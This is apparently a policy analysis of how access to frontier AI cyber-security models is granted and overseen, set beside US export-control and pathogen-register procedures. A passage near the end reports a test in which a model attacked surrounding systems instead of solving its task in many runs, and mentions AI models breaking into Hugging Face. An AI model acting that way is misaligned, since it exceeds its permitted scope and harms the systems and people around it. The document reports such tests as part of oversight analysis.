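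Approval should also make the government answerable for its choices, but the GPT-5.6 arrangement seems not to have done so. If one of the 20 partners had misused Sol, OpenAI could have said that officials had approved that partner, and the White House could have said that it grants no permissions. A written reply from a named office would prevent that. A developer might still check its customers less carefully because it expects officials to catch any problems, so it should record its own checks too.

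### Testing models and choosing customers

Altman accepted extensive safety testing but objected to the government picking customers. That distinction makes sense for the version of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI released to the public, because safeguard tests measure how well a model's safeguards resist attempts to bypass them, and the result doesn't depend on which customers get access first. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran additional tests on GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then dropped the access list 13 days after the preview began.

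Choosing customers therefore seems to have been a way to limit the risk while testing continued. This might have been unnecessary if the tests had started earlier. The request may have delayed the release by less than the full 13 days, because OpenAI had more of its own testing to do. It planned to have outside experts keep attacking the safeguards during the preview, and it wanted to learn from partners whether those safeguards blocked legitimate work.

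The distinction does not hold for a model that is acceptable only for certain users. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the approved organisations could also get versions of GPT-5.6 with relaxed safeguards. No test could show that such a version was safe for everyone, so someone has to decide who counts as a defender. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that decision, which is a reason to involve the government.

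Even then, officials could use the test results to set conditions for access, such as an ownership check and proof that the customer defends its own systems, and let the developer apply them, rather than approve customers one at a time. That would preserve much of what Altman wanted while giving the government influence over who gets the riskiest versions. It would work only if officials could inspect the developer's decisions afterwards.

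### Federal steps after July

The government's role continued after the GPT-5.6 preview. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that two people told CNBC on 17 July that the administration was now dictating which companies and other organisations could use the latest frontier models. A White House official again denied that the administration approved releases.

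The administration said it had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the beginning of August, but it did not publish the document. The framework should identify the trusted partners that get early access, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People briefed on it told Axios that it covers only closed models and requires detailed logs of who uses a model during the 30-day review. Even the developer's employees would have limited access. It was still unclear who the trusted partners were and whether a foreign government could become one.

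Secrecy makes the framework harder to follow as well as harder to criticise. According to Axios, officials presented the final version at a meeting in early August but did not let attendees scan or photograph it, so companies are essentially relying on memory. If a company and an official later disagree about whether a new partner requires advance notice, only the official will be able to check the text. *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, in The Information, nevertheless describes membership of the trusted-partner programme as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

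Some critics want these decisions made in the open. Congresswoman Lori Trahan is co-sponsoring a bipartisan bill to put oversight of advanced AI under a civilian-led federal framework. She argued that this work belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). A company that failed to become a trusted partner would then have a better chance of finding out why.

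The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September deals mainly with how they control their own models. On 3 December officials met the signatories to set deadlines for implementing it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and a board committee should have met to review compliance. None of these milestones concerns customer lists. An auditor could compare a developer's approved customers with its active accounts, but the announced work is to monitor model safety, including whether models get into computer systems in unexpected ways.

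## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and verification by tier

OpenAI chose each of its 20 or so GPT-5.6 partners, so it could give officials their names. Trusted Access for Cyber, its standing programme for security work, takes open applications and admits the people and organisations that pass OpenAI's checks. A programme like this can grow to thousands of members, and it has no finished list for a government to approve.

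### The tiers of May 2026

When OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, it described three levels of access.

| | GPT-5.5, default | GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Any user | Verified defenders | A smaller group, at first defenders of critical infrastructure |
| Extra checks | None | Identity, purpose and account security | Stronger verification, approved uses and closer monitoring |
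| What the model will do | Review code, model threats, write patches | Also analyse malware, take programs apart and write exploits to test patches | Also help with authorised break-in tests |
| What it still refuses | Working exploits and other risky requests | Stealing passwords, hiding in a network, deploying malware, attacking other people's systems | Some advanced requests; the ban on abuse still applies |

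The top two tiers differed mainly in what the model would agree to do. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse less and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. In OpenAI's published example, a user asked to try an exploit on a live server. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access offered only to help check whether the user's own systems were exposed. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool for attacking the server and used it to break into a local test machine.

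In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives members general-purpose models with fewer filters, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with its usual safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access, which removes filters around the model but does not stop the model itself from refusing. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 per cent, and the new GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0 per cent.

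Blue access is risky, although these figures make it look almost harmless. In another OpenAI test, models had to turn a flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a full exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber in the standard version of that test. Someone who got Blue access under a false name would therefore gain a good deal, even if the model refused the most blatant requests.

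### An individual applicant

A freelance researcher who looks for flaws in open-source software might want Blue access. Under the rules OpenAI had in place in November 2026, she would first need a paid plan and a setting called Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways of signing in. One must be a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy off it, so a passkey saved on her phone does not meet this requirement.

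The applicant can start the identity check only after that. OpenAI rejects anyone the check shows to be under 18, and it does not offer Daybreak in every region. According to its June overview, OpenAI also considers the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others. The overview does not specify how much weight each factor gets.

From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individuals who used its most capable and permissive models to have Advanced Account Security. In August it said that every individual member would need a hardware key from 1 September, and it later extended the deadline for existing members to 1 October.

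OpenAI continues to screen the researcher's requests after approval, and may block them, slow them down or send them to another model. Screening works less well where OpenAI cannot see what a customer is doing. In April, according to Botcrawl, OpenAI warned that it might limit its more permissive models for customers whose data it did not keep and for those who used them through another company's platform.

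The researcher can lose access without doing anything suspicious. If she turns off Advanced Account Security, removes her only qualifying key or lets her paid plan expire, OpenAI can withdraw its approval. Even after fixing the problem, she has to reapply, and after a security lapse she must also repeat the identity check.

Some users say they got stuck at this point. The poster of the forum thread *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* lost access on 7 July over an ineligible plan and then could not pass verification again. OpenAI's email had told the user to contact Support about any error, but Support replied that it could not override the result. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member since April had a work account that could not use Advanced Account Security. At Support's suggestion, the member opened a personal account, which then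 failed the check. OpenAI's general rules for business accounts let each person verify only one account. If Trusted Access works the same way, Support's advice may have caused the failure. These complaints are unconfirmed, and members who had no trouble would have had little reason to post.

### Refusals and appeals

In August OpenAI stated that verification "does not support retries or appeals". By November it allowed another attempt if the verification page offered one, but it still did not describe anyone who would reconsider a decision at the applicant's request. Support cannot change the result or explain which check the applicant failed. A South Korean user in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* reported failing a preliminary check before the identity check began, and Support would not share the criteria for that check either.

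Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because fraudsters who learned exactly which check had caught them could get past it next time. But OpenAI could give a broad reason, such as an unreadable document or an unsupported country, without helping them much, and could have a second person review disputed cases. Honest applicants would gain most from this, since fraudsters can try again with another identity.

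OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts after correcting what it called a technical issue in its verification process. It apologised and told the people affected to apply again, with no guarantee of regaining access. A defender halfway through an investigation would have had to stop or switch to a different model.

### A company applicant

A regional electricity company that wants access for its security team would apply through OpenAI's form for companies. The Lithuanian edition, *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, has fields for details of the organisation, a main contact, any existing relationship with OpenAI and the planned use. The employee who submits the form shows an official identity document and confirms their authority to sign. The company must tell OpenAI if any of its answers change materially, and failing to do so is a serious breach of contract.

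On paper, OpenAI controls access down to the individual employee. Its terms define approved credentials as the customer company's account, that company's API keys (codes that let software use the model) and the user IDs that OpenAI has approved. The customer company may give access only to staff who need it, and must report any suspected unauthorised use immediately. An administrator also has to switch on Daybreak for a particular project. In its June rules, OpenAI told companies to keep this work out of any account that powers products for their customers.

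The electricity company can simply attest that its staff log in with a phishing-resistant method. The freelancer has to register a physical key whose model OpenAI verifies electronically. OpenAI therefore has better evidence about how the freelancer logs in than about how the company's staff do, although a break-in at the company could do more damage.

OpenAI can suspend or end a company's access at its sole discretion and without a refund. It can also demand more documents before letting the company continue. Government bodies apply through a separate track, which contractors may use only to support an approved government mission. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told reporters in Seoul that public institutions often had different requirements from private companies, according to Digital Today.

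### What counts as an addition

OpenAI routinely admits new members to its programme, and more people or systems can also gain access to a permissive model without appearing on a list of members.

Access can expand without any change to the names on the list. A company may add employees, and a security firm may take on new clients. Under OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), approved partners such as Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare can use the models on behalf of customers, who never get direct access. OpenAI may also put a stronger model into an existing tier, which could matter more than adding a thousand members. By November, for example, approved Blue members could use GPT-6 Sol with reduced refusals, although some had joined when the tier offered GPT-5.6 Sol.

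OpenAI has stricter requirements for Red, its top tier. Members who already had GPT-5.5-Cyber did not automatically get into Red. A Red organisation that wants the later GPT-6 Cyber needs another approval and must tell OpenAI which internet addresses it will connect from.

OpenAI's published material about the programme does not describe a government approving each member beforehand. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that OpenAI previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber for the White House, the Commerce Department's testing centre and some congressional committees, but previewing a model does not show officials who will use it. Approving 5,000 members by name would take about four years at five checks per working day.

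A government can instead review the criteria, audit a sample of decisions and ask for totals. The criteria should come first, because under a bad rule OpenAI would keep admitting the wrong people until someone changed it. Audits can then show whether OpenAI follows its own rules. If 50 of 5,000 members should have failed the checks, an auditor who examined 300 files at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If only five members were unsuitable, the chance would fall to roughly one in four, and the auditor might also miss a good forgery. Sampling can therefore detect careless vetting but is unlikely to find a few foreign agents. To look for them, OpenAI could send members' names in batches, after admission, to a government office for comparison with intelligence records. That would worry many independent researchers, so it makes most sense for Red.

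Totals are the easiest information for OpenAI to provide. In its May announcement and its August and September posts on Daybreak and Astra, OpenAI does not say how many applicants it has admitted, refused or removed. Publishing those numbers by tier, country and broad reason would reveal very little to an attacker. Readers could see, for instance, whether OpenAI ever removes anyone for misuse or mostly removes people whose subscriptions have lapsed.

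### Reach and misuse

The best argument for open applications is that nobody at OpenAI or in a government knows every small team that maintains important software. An open process lets these teams apply, though they may still be unable to afford access. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI promises $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support for people protecting essential services.

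Defenders suffer when models refuse to help them. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response, that they refused, and that it turned to an open Chinese model instead. Prior approval for security work might have prevented the refusals. But any access list can achieve only so much, because attackers can use open models too.

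There is less evidence about how much small defenders have gained. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps said GPT-5.6-Cyber had completed work in under a day that earlier models had not completed after weeks of intermittent effort. However, OpenAI chose to publish that quotation, and SpecterOps is a specialist security firm, not a volunteer maintainer. OpenAI's own researchers used the model to find more than 400 serious vulnerabilities in the core of one operating system. This is evidence of the model's ability, but an organisation with a short list of good researchers could have found those vulnerabilities too.

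Identity checks cannot reveal intentions. They should stop people from using invented names and make it harder to return after a ban, but a criminal with a clean record can show a real passport or pay someone else to. OpenAI's verification error is another reason for caution, although the company has not said whether the error let in anyone unsuitable.

Hardware keys are a strong defence against stolen passwords. They protect less against theft of the API keys that a company's software uses, because a thief who copies an API key may not need to sign in. Restricting the internet addresses from which a customer can connect would stop many such thieves, and OpenAI already requires this for GPT-6 Cyber. Extending the requirement to any company using Red through the API would be sensible.

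Misuse by verified staff is the hardest problem. A penetration tester can send much the same requests when working for a client as when attacking someone without permission. OpenAI relies on monitoring and the threat of losing access to prevent this. Its posts on Daybreak describe no case of a verified member misusing a model. Without figures on removals, outsiders cannot tell whether misuse is rare or OpenAI has not disclosed it.

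Vetting users also does not stop a model from overstepping its instructions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, of whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of solving a hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. An honest Blue member could therefore cause harm by giving Sol a difficult job and too much freedom. OpenAI advises members to isolate such work from the internet and sensitive systems, but mostly does not require these precautions.

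### Access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities

On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal safety policy. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided to release Astra widely but limit its most advanced cyber uses to a small group of "alpha testers".

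Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported two days later that Astra was going first to a limited set of Daybreak organisations and would reach paying ChatGPT customers and developers in the coming days. OpenAI relied on safeguards for those customers. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also made Astra more cautious for accounts it considered higher risk, which amounts to a tier below the default that users can be placed in without applying.

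A spokesperson told Forlini that the alpha testers were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. They included the US government and companies already in Trusted Access, but OpenAI declined to name them. It published no detailed criteria for choosing among the many Trusted Access members who would fit that description. So for its most dangerous capabilities, OpenAI went back to something close to Anthropic's hand-picked list. Neither Forlini's report nor OpenAI's announcement says whether officials saw or approved the names.

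OpenAI planned to extend advanced access through Blue once it was confident that Astra's safeguards could distinguish attack from defence. Progress was slower than that plan suggested, and in November OpenAI still applied Astra's standard safeguards to Blue members and required Red for reduced refusals. It said it was working on bringing reduced refusals to Blue and suggested that members use GPT-6 Sol or Luna in the meantime. This order is reasonable, but a small defender who qualifies only for Blue can use Astra only with safeguards that, as OpenAI warned before the launch, sometimes stop legitimate security work.

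### Google's Fairwind Program and Gemini 4 Argon

Google launched its own access programme, Fairwind, on 2 September. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, says the programme had more than 650 partners worldwide and gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose technology many others use. The programme's first restricted model was Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber.

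Fairwind is open to organisations, with no obvious way for an independent researcher to join. Organisations apply through Google's cloud sales staff, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says Google runs background checks on their security history and "record of ethical operations". Members may give the model only to internal teams that handle security, incident response or penetration testing, and they must track how those employees use it. The tracking records could help an investigator after a misuse, provided the suspected employee could not edit them.

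Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September and restricted initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). It is unclear whether Argon's first users went through Fairwind. Flynn's post came out four weeks before the announcement, and Google DeepMind's description of the programme does not mention Argon. The Fairwind rules show how Google vets customers for its cyber models, but not who approved Argon's first users or what those users had to prove.

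## The Validated End-User list in US export control

The Validated End-User list names foreign companies that can receive sensitive American technology without a separate licence for each sale. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is responsible for export controls, runs it. A US supplier normally needs a licence to ship controlled chipmaking equipment to a factory in China. If the factory is on the list, according to BIS, any exporter can ship the items named in the factory's entry as soon as an order arrives. BIS created the list for China with a rule in the Federal Register (2007) and later extended it to India. The list has written rules on who must report changes and how the government approves them. Anthropic and the White House seem to have lacked such rules in the spring of 2026.

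### What an applicant discloses

BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists what an application must contain. Either the user or a company that wants to supply it can apply. The applicant must give every name under which the user does business, the street address of every site in the country, and details of the user's owners, subsidiaries, joint ventures and any ties to governments or military organisations. The applicant must also list each item the user wants to receive, with its number in the official catalogue of controlled goods and its intended use. Someone with authority to bind the user signs a promise to keep records, respect the limits on use and let US officials inspect the site.

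An ordinary factory has to provide little information on the form about its physical or computer security, although officials do consider whether it can prevent diversion. Data centres, which BIS added to the programme in October 2024 because of their advanced AI chips, have to provide much more. Their operators must describe how they guard the building, monitor the network, vet staff and handle incidents.

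Amendments from January 2025, still in BIS's published regulations in May 2026, also require data-centre operators to report joint ventures with companies based in China and certain other countries. Such a rule would have required SK Telecom to declare its venture with China Unicom. The published list contained no data centres in May 2026, so nobody knows how well these rules work in practice.

### Who decides and what they publish

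The End-User Review Committee decides who gets on the list. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes other agencies. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee must agree unanimously to add a user or a new item, but needs only a majority to remove one. The Defense Department could therefore keep a company off the list alone, but would need other agencies' votes to remove one. The same committee also decides who is on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that US companies generally need a licence to supply. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, it adds names to that list by majority and removes them only by unanimous vote, so for both lists, restricting trade takes fewer votes than allowing it.

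The committee has 30 days to decide after its members receive the complete application, not counting time spent waiting for more information. An agency that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a more senior committee. Officials can also nominate a company, but they must notify the company first, and it can decline.

The published entry is short. This is what BIS listed in May 2024 for Samsung's plant in Xi'an, which makes NAND memory, the kind of chip that stores data when the power is off:

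| Field | Samsung's entry |
|---|---|
| Company | Samsung China Semiconductor Co., Ltd. |
| Site | No. 1999, North Xiaohe Road, Xi'an |
| Permitted items | Anything under US export rules needed to develop or make NAND memory, except extreme ultraviolet equipment (machines that print the finest chip patterns) and its special parts, software and technology |
| History | References to five Federal Register notices, from July 2013 to October 2023 |

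BIS added the references in its *Technical Amendment to the Authorization Validated End-User Regulations* (2011). Readers can use them to work out what a plant was allowed to receive on a given date, which nobody outside Anthropic and the government can do for a member of Project Glasswing.

### Changing an entry

BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* treats the information in a company's application as a continuing statement of fact, so any material change must be reported to BIS "promptly", both while the application is pending and after the company is listed. The rule sets no deadline in days and does not define a material change, but a new owner or a new site would surely qualify.

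The committee then decides whether to amend the entry. Its voting rules cover adding and removing users and items, but do not mention changes of owner or address. Once the committee makes a final decision, every member agency is considered to have consented to publication. A senior Commerce official informs the company, and BIS publishes the new entry in the Federal Register. Changes can take effect on the day of publication, as they did with an amendment in July 2012 (BIS, 2012) and when *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023) widened the entries for Samsung and the South Korean chipmaker SK hynix.

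The general rules don't settle whether the authorisation continues while the committee considers a new owner. The entry for a plant in Dalian suggests that it can in practice. SK hynix finished buying the plant from Intel in early 2025, but it was still on the list under Intel's name that August, as Export Compliance Daily (2025) noted. The companies may well have reported the sale on time, but a supplier that checked the list that summer would have found the plant under its previous owner's name.

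BIS has stricter rules for some related lists, including its lists of approved chip designers and of approved firms that package and test chips. A company on either list must request a modification if its name or control changes, and the committee assesses a new owner against all the original criteria. Under the January 2025 rules, some data-centre operators must give 180 days' notice before any chips go to a new location. An operator can show suppliers its approval letter until BIS updates the published list. This avoids a delay, but the published list may not include every approved operator.

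### Inspections and records

Before the first shipment, the exporter must get a signed certification from the user about how it will use the goods. The exporter must also tell the user in writing which goods it is sending under the authorisation, a duty that BIS added in *Revisions to Authorization Validated End-User Provisions* (2012). Both sides keep a copy. If a company resells a machine it should have kept, an inspector can find the shipment in both sets of records and see that the machine is missing from the factory.

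Companies that re-export American goods from a third country also report to BIS every year, giving each user's name and address and the quantity and value of the goods. BIS can ask to see anyone's records and can visit the site. Companies must keep the records for five years.

Inspection works less well for the software and technical know-how that some entries also cover. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, is allowed to send some of its Chinese sites the technology for developing and producing certain machines. Someone could copy that technology and leave the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

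### The 2025 revocations

On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that Samsung's plant in Xi'an, SK hynix's plant in Wuxi and the Dalian plant would lose their status. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) appeared in the Federal Register on 2 September and took effect 120 days later, on 31 December. The rule's only explanation is that the committee had decided to remove the three companies.

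BIS gave more of a reason in a press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), which called the programme a "Biden-era loophole" and promised to put the companies "on par with their competitors". The "Biden-era" label is misleading, since the programme dates from 2007 and both Korean companies were on the list by 2013, though BIS greatly widened what they could receive while Biden was president. The argument about competition would apply even to a company that had never misused anything.

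TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, lost its status for a plant in Nanjing on the same day. It said the US government had notified it directly, according to Fortune (2025). The published rule does not mention TSMC, and the Nanjing plant was not on the official list in May 2024. TSMC apparently got its status privately, perhaps after that date, so anyone who relied on the list would have missed a major chip plant.

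BIS expected the three published removals to produce 1,000 extra licence applications a year. It estimated that filling in the forms would take 495 hours, or about half an hour per application, not counting the wait for an answer. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS planned to license supplies for the existing plants but not for their expansion.

The government eventually issued annual licences, which probably spared the companies most of the individual licence applications. Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* reported that the two Korean companies had permission to bring equipment into China during 2026. TSMC received an annual licence that lets its suppliers ship to Nanjing without individual licences, according to a Reuters report reposted by LexisNexis. These annual licences are close to the companies' old status, except that they expire each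 year.

In August, Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades as US tool risks* that both Korean companies were spending more on equipment for their Chinese NAND plants through 2027, even though their future access to Western tools had become harder to predict. They had adapted to the new system, but were planning beyond the period their licences covered.

### What four months' notice was worth

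TSMC received its new licence before the old status expired, and said this kept its plant running without interruption. By contrast, users of Mythos 5 lost access within hours of the 12 June 2026 order.

The chipmakers and their suppliers also knew the exact date of the change, so they could apply for licences, bring deliveries forward and ask their governments to negotiate. With similar notice, a hospital or bank that builds a restricted model into its security work could finish urgent repairs or move to another model.

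The notice period was BIS's choice. According to its text, the rule was legally exempt from the usual delay before a regulation takes effect, and section 748.15 guarantees no minimum notice period, so BIS could have ended the plants' status on the day of publication.

Giving notice is a bad idea when officials suspect the user. During four months' notice, a dishonest factory could stockpile equipment, and a spy with access to Mythos could look for vulnerabilities. The regulations allow BIS to suspend a user or revoke only part of an authorisation. A developer and a government could similarly agree to give several months' notice of policy changes but suspend a user immediately if there is evidence against it.

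### Applying the rules to AI models

The biggest difference is legal. A supplier needs a licence to ship controlled equipment to an unlisted Chinese factory, so it has to check who is on the list. Before 12 June 2026, Anthropic did not need a licence to give anyone Mythos. The government's approval of 111 organisations therefore gave them no legal permission that the roughly 50 others lacked. Copying the committee and the forms would not change this unless a law or contract also required approval.

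A chip plant has a fixed address and machines too large to move unnoticed, but a company can use an AI model from anywhere, and an employee can share a login without removing anything from the building. An entry for a restricted model should therefore record the company's accounts, the model version and the permitted work instead of a street address. Inspectors would learn more from the developer's usage logs than from visiting the customer, although the logs may not show who is using an account.

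The data-centre rules are closer to what an access list for an AI model would need. The 2024 version required operators to report twice a year who their customers were and what those customers used the computers for. The January 2025 amendments dropped the description of use and kept the customer list only for operators approved for a single country. They also require operators to log usage, including use through other companies' software interfaces. But the amendments state that they do not prohibit giving customers remote access to AI models, which the Commerce Department restricted 17 months later.

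Reports twice a year would be too slow for model access, since a list of current customers could miss an organisation whose membership was as brief as SK Telecom's. But a developer can cut a customer off within minutes, so checking some organisations after they join is less risky for the government than it would be with a machine already installed in a factory in China.

The committee would struggle with the number of organisations on an AI access list. In May 2024, after 17 years, the published Validated End-User list had 11 companies. BIS removed three in December 2024, according to *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024), and another three a year later, which left five. By comparison, Project Glasswing reached about 200 organisations in two months. Unanimous votes might still suit a small group with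 access to the most permissive models.

Publishing the list is less necessary for models than for equipment. Any exporter in the world might want to supply a listed factory, so all exporters need to see its entry. Customers reach Mythos through Anthropic and a few cloud companies, which could share a private register with the government. That register could still include a dated history of each entry, as the BIS list does, and an auditor could check it without publishing the names.

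The duty to report changes would carry over almost unchanged, but "promptly" is too vague a deadline for a product that a new owner can start using the same day. The rules could require a customer to tell the developer about a change of control before it takes effect, and give the developer one working day to inform the government. If the customer missed its deadline, the developer could suspend the account until someone had checked the new owner.

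## The US register of people who may handle dangerous pathogens

A US laboratory that wants to work with anthrax, Ebola or any of several dozen other dangerous organisms and toxins first needs a certificate from the Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the programme jointly with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture. Unlike the Validated End-User list, which names only companies and their sites, the pathogen register also names every person with access to the material. A laboratory needs approval before it lets a new person start work or uses a new room.

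### Registering a laboratory

Part 73 of Title 42 of the federal regulations sets the rules for biological agents that threaten people (eCFR, *Select Agents and Toxins*, as of August 2026). An applicant lists the agents it wants, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. Officials then inspect the site. If they approve it, the certificate covers one location and specific agents and activities, and lasts at most three years.

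The FBI also checks the institution itself and anyone who owns at least half of it or manages the people with access. Government agencies and public universities are exempt from these checks. The checks would probably have turned up little about SK Telecom, because they cover the individuals in control and not a parent company's business in China.

Each institution must name a Responsible Official, who also has to pass an FBI check. The official must have the authority to act for the institution and be physically present there. They inspect every registered space once a year and are responsible for compliance. If they leave, the institution must tell the government immediately and can keep working with its pathogens only if it appoints another approved person. The rules allow a deputy to be approved in advance, which would be wise for many institutions.

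Each institution has one lead agency, either CDC or APHIS, even when both oversee it, so a laboratory knows which office to tell about a change. A similar arrangement could have prevented much of the dispute over whether Anthropic had told the government a partner's name.

### One new researcher

Suppose a microbiologist joins a university laboratory that studies plague. The Responsible Official adds her to the registration through the programme's online system, eFSAP, which generates a number for the FBI. She sends her details to the FBI, whose Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group searches electronic records.

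Under the statute, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the search is meant to establish whether the applicant is a "restricted person", whom the law bars outright. It also checks whether any federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects her of certain crimes, of knowing involvement with a terrorist or violent group, or of being an agent of a foreign power. Officials may refuse her on suspicion alone. The laboratory therefore benefits from intelligence it could never collect itself, without having to see the evidence.

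Plague belongs to Tier 1, the group of agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, so the university must also judge her suitability before she starts and keep monitoring it afterwards, partly through reports from her colleagues. Anyone with unescorted access to smallpox needs a Top Secret clearance.

A researcher cannot start experiments with regulated agents, even under supervision, until CDC or APHIS approves her. Before then, she may enter the laboratory only under continuous escort and only for jobs that don't involve the agents, such as repairs. The rules define access as possessing an agent or being able to gain possession of one, so giving her a key to the freezer where the agents are kept would break them. Anthropic, by contrast, lets an approved organisation's administrators add people without a new application.

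A person's approval expires after three years at most, and the FBI then has to check them again. If officials refuse someone approval, that person has 180 days to appeal in writing, whereas OpenAI's published rules for Trusted Access describe no appeal.

When she leaves, the Responsible Official must immediately tell CDC or APHIS that her access has ended and why. If she was also working at another laboratory as an approved visitor, that laboratory's Responsible Official must also be told immediately. The university's security plan must cover changing locks and access permissions after staff changes. If she ran her own research group, the university must also take a complete inventory of the agents she kept in long-term storage.

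### One new room

If a registered laboratory wants to use the room next door, its Responsible Official must apply to amend the certificate before the laboratory moves anything in. To apply, the Responsible Official resubmits the relevant pages of the original application. Officials may ask for an updated security or biosafety plan, or inspect the room. The laboratory must wait for written approval, because Part 73 states that "no change may be made" without it.

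The same rule covers changes of ownership, new agents and new kinds of work. In 2024, officials approved 960 amendments that needed their review (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025). Of these, 551 changed the description of previously approved research, and only 47 concerned rooms or suites. Laboratories evidently change their research far more often than their premises, so an access list for AI models would probably also need frequent amendments if each approval specified the permitted work.

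### Sending a sample to another laboratory

To send plague bacteria to a colleague elsewhere, the laboratory needs CDC or APHIS to authorise each shipment. Normally both laboratories must already be registered for plague. The authorisation lasts 30 days but becomes void immediately if the facts behind it change, for example if the recipient's certificate changes. An approved person must pack the sample. The recipient must confirm to the government within two business days that the sample has arrived, or report the delay if it is more than 48 hours late.

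Officials approved 231 transfers in 2024, and laboratories completed 188. Some of the others may have lapsed or arrived in 2025. Because the government receives a form at each end, it can tell an approved transfer from a completed one. Nobody has published the equivalent figures for the 111 organisations approved for Mythos.

Hospitals cannot follow this procedure for every sample, because they don't know whether blood contains plague until they test it. Diagnostic laboratories are therefore exempt from registration if they report any dangerous pathogen they find, keep it secure and, in most cases, destroy or transfer it within seven days. Diagnostic and registered laboratories submitted 1,484 such reports in 2024.

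### What the checks find

The most recent annual report covers 2024.

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered institutions at year end | 230 |
| People approved for access at year end | 8,902 |
| Approvals granted, including renewals | 4,210 |
| People refused as restricted persons | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

Officials refused about one person for every 234 they approved. The most common reason, in seven of the 18 refusals, was that the person was in the United States unlawfully, which has little to do with bioterrorism. The checks may be useful even with so few refusals, because people who expect to fail may never apply. But a records search will miss a dangerous person with a clean record. Colleagues might notice warning signs, which seems a good reason for the extra monitoring in Tier 1.

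The inspections may do more than the FBI checks to make laboratories follow the rules. Inspectors can arrive without warning, and there were almost as many inspections that year as there were institutions. Officials also referred 14 matters to the FBI for possible investigation in the same year.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

In 2015 officials discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army test site in Utah, had shipped live anthrax to other laboratories. Staff there had tried to kill the bacteria and believed they had succeeded. Dead anthrax is exempt from the select agent rules, so nobody required the recipients to hold a certificate or their staff to pass FBI checks, and the shipments did not go through the authorisation process for live agents.

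Even a perfectly accurate register would not have stopped the shipments. They went out because Dugway failed both to kill all the bacteria and to detect that some had survived. Confirming that bacteria are dead is difficult because testing a sample can easily miss survivors. If, for illustration, 2 per cent of vials contained live spores and a laboratory tested ten vials at random, it would have only an 18 per cent chance of finding any.

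The exemption would also have made the material harder to trace, because labs don't file transfer forms for dead bacteria. Anyone looking for the recipients had to rely on Dugway's own records, and then on those of any recipient that had passed samples on.

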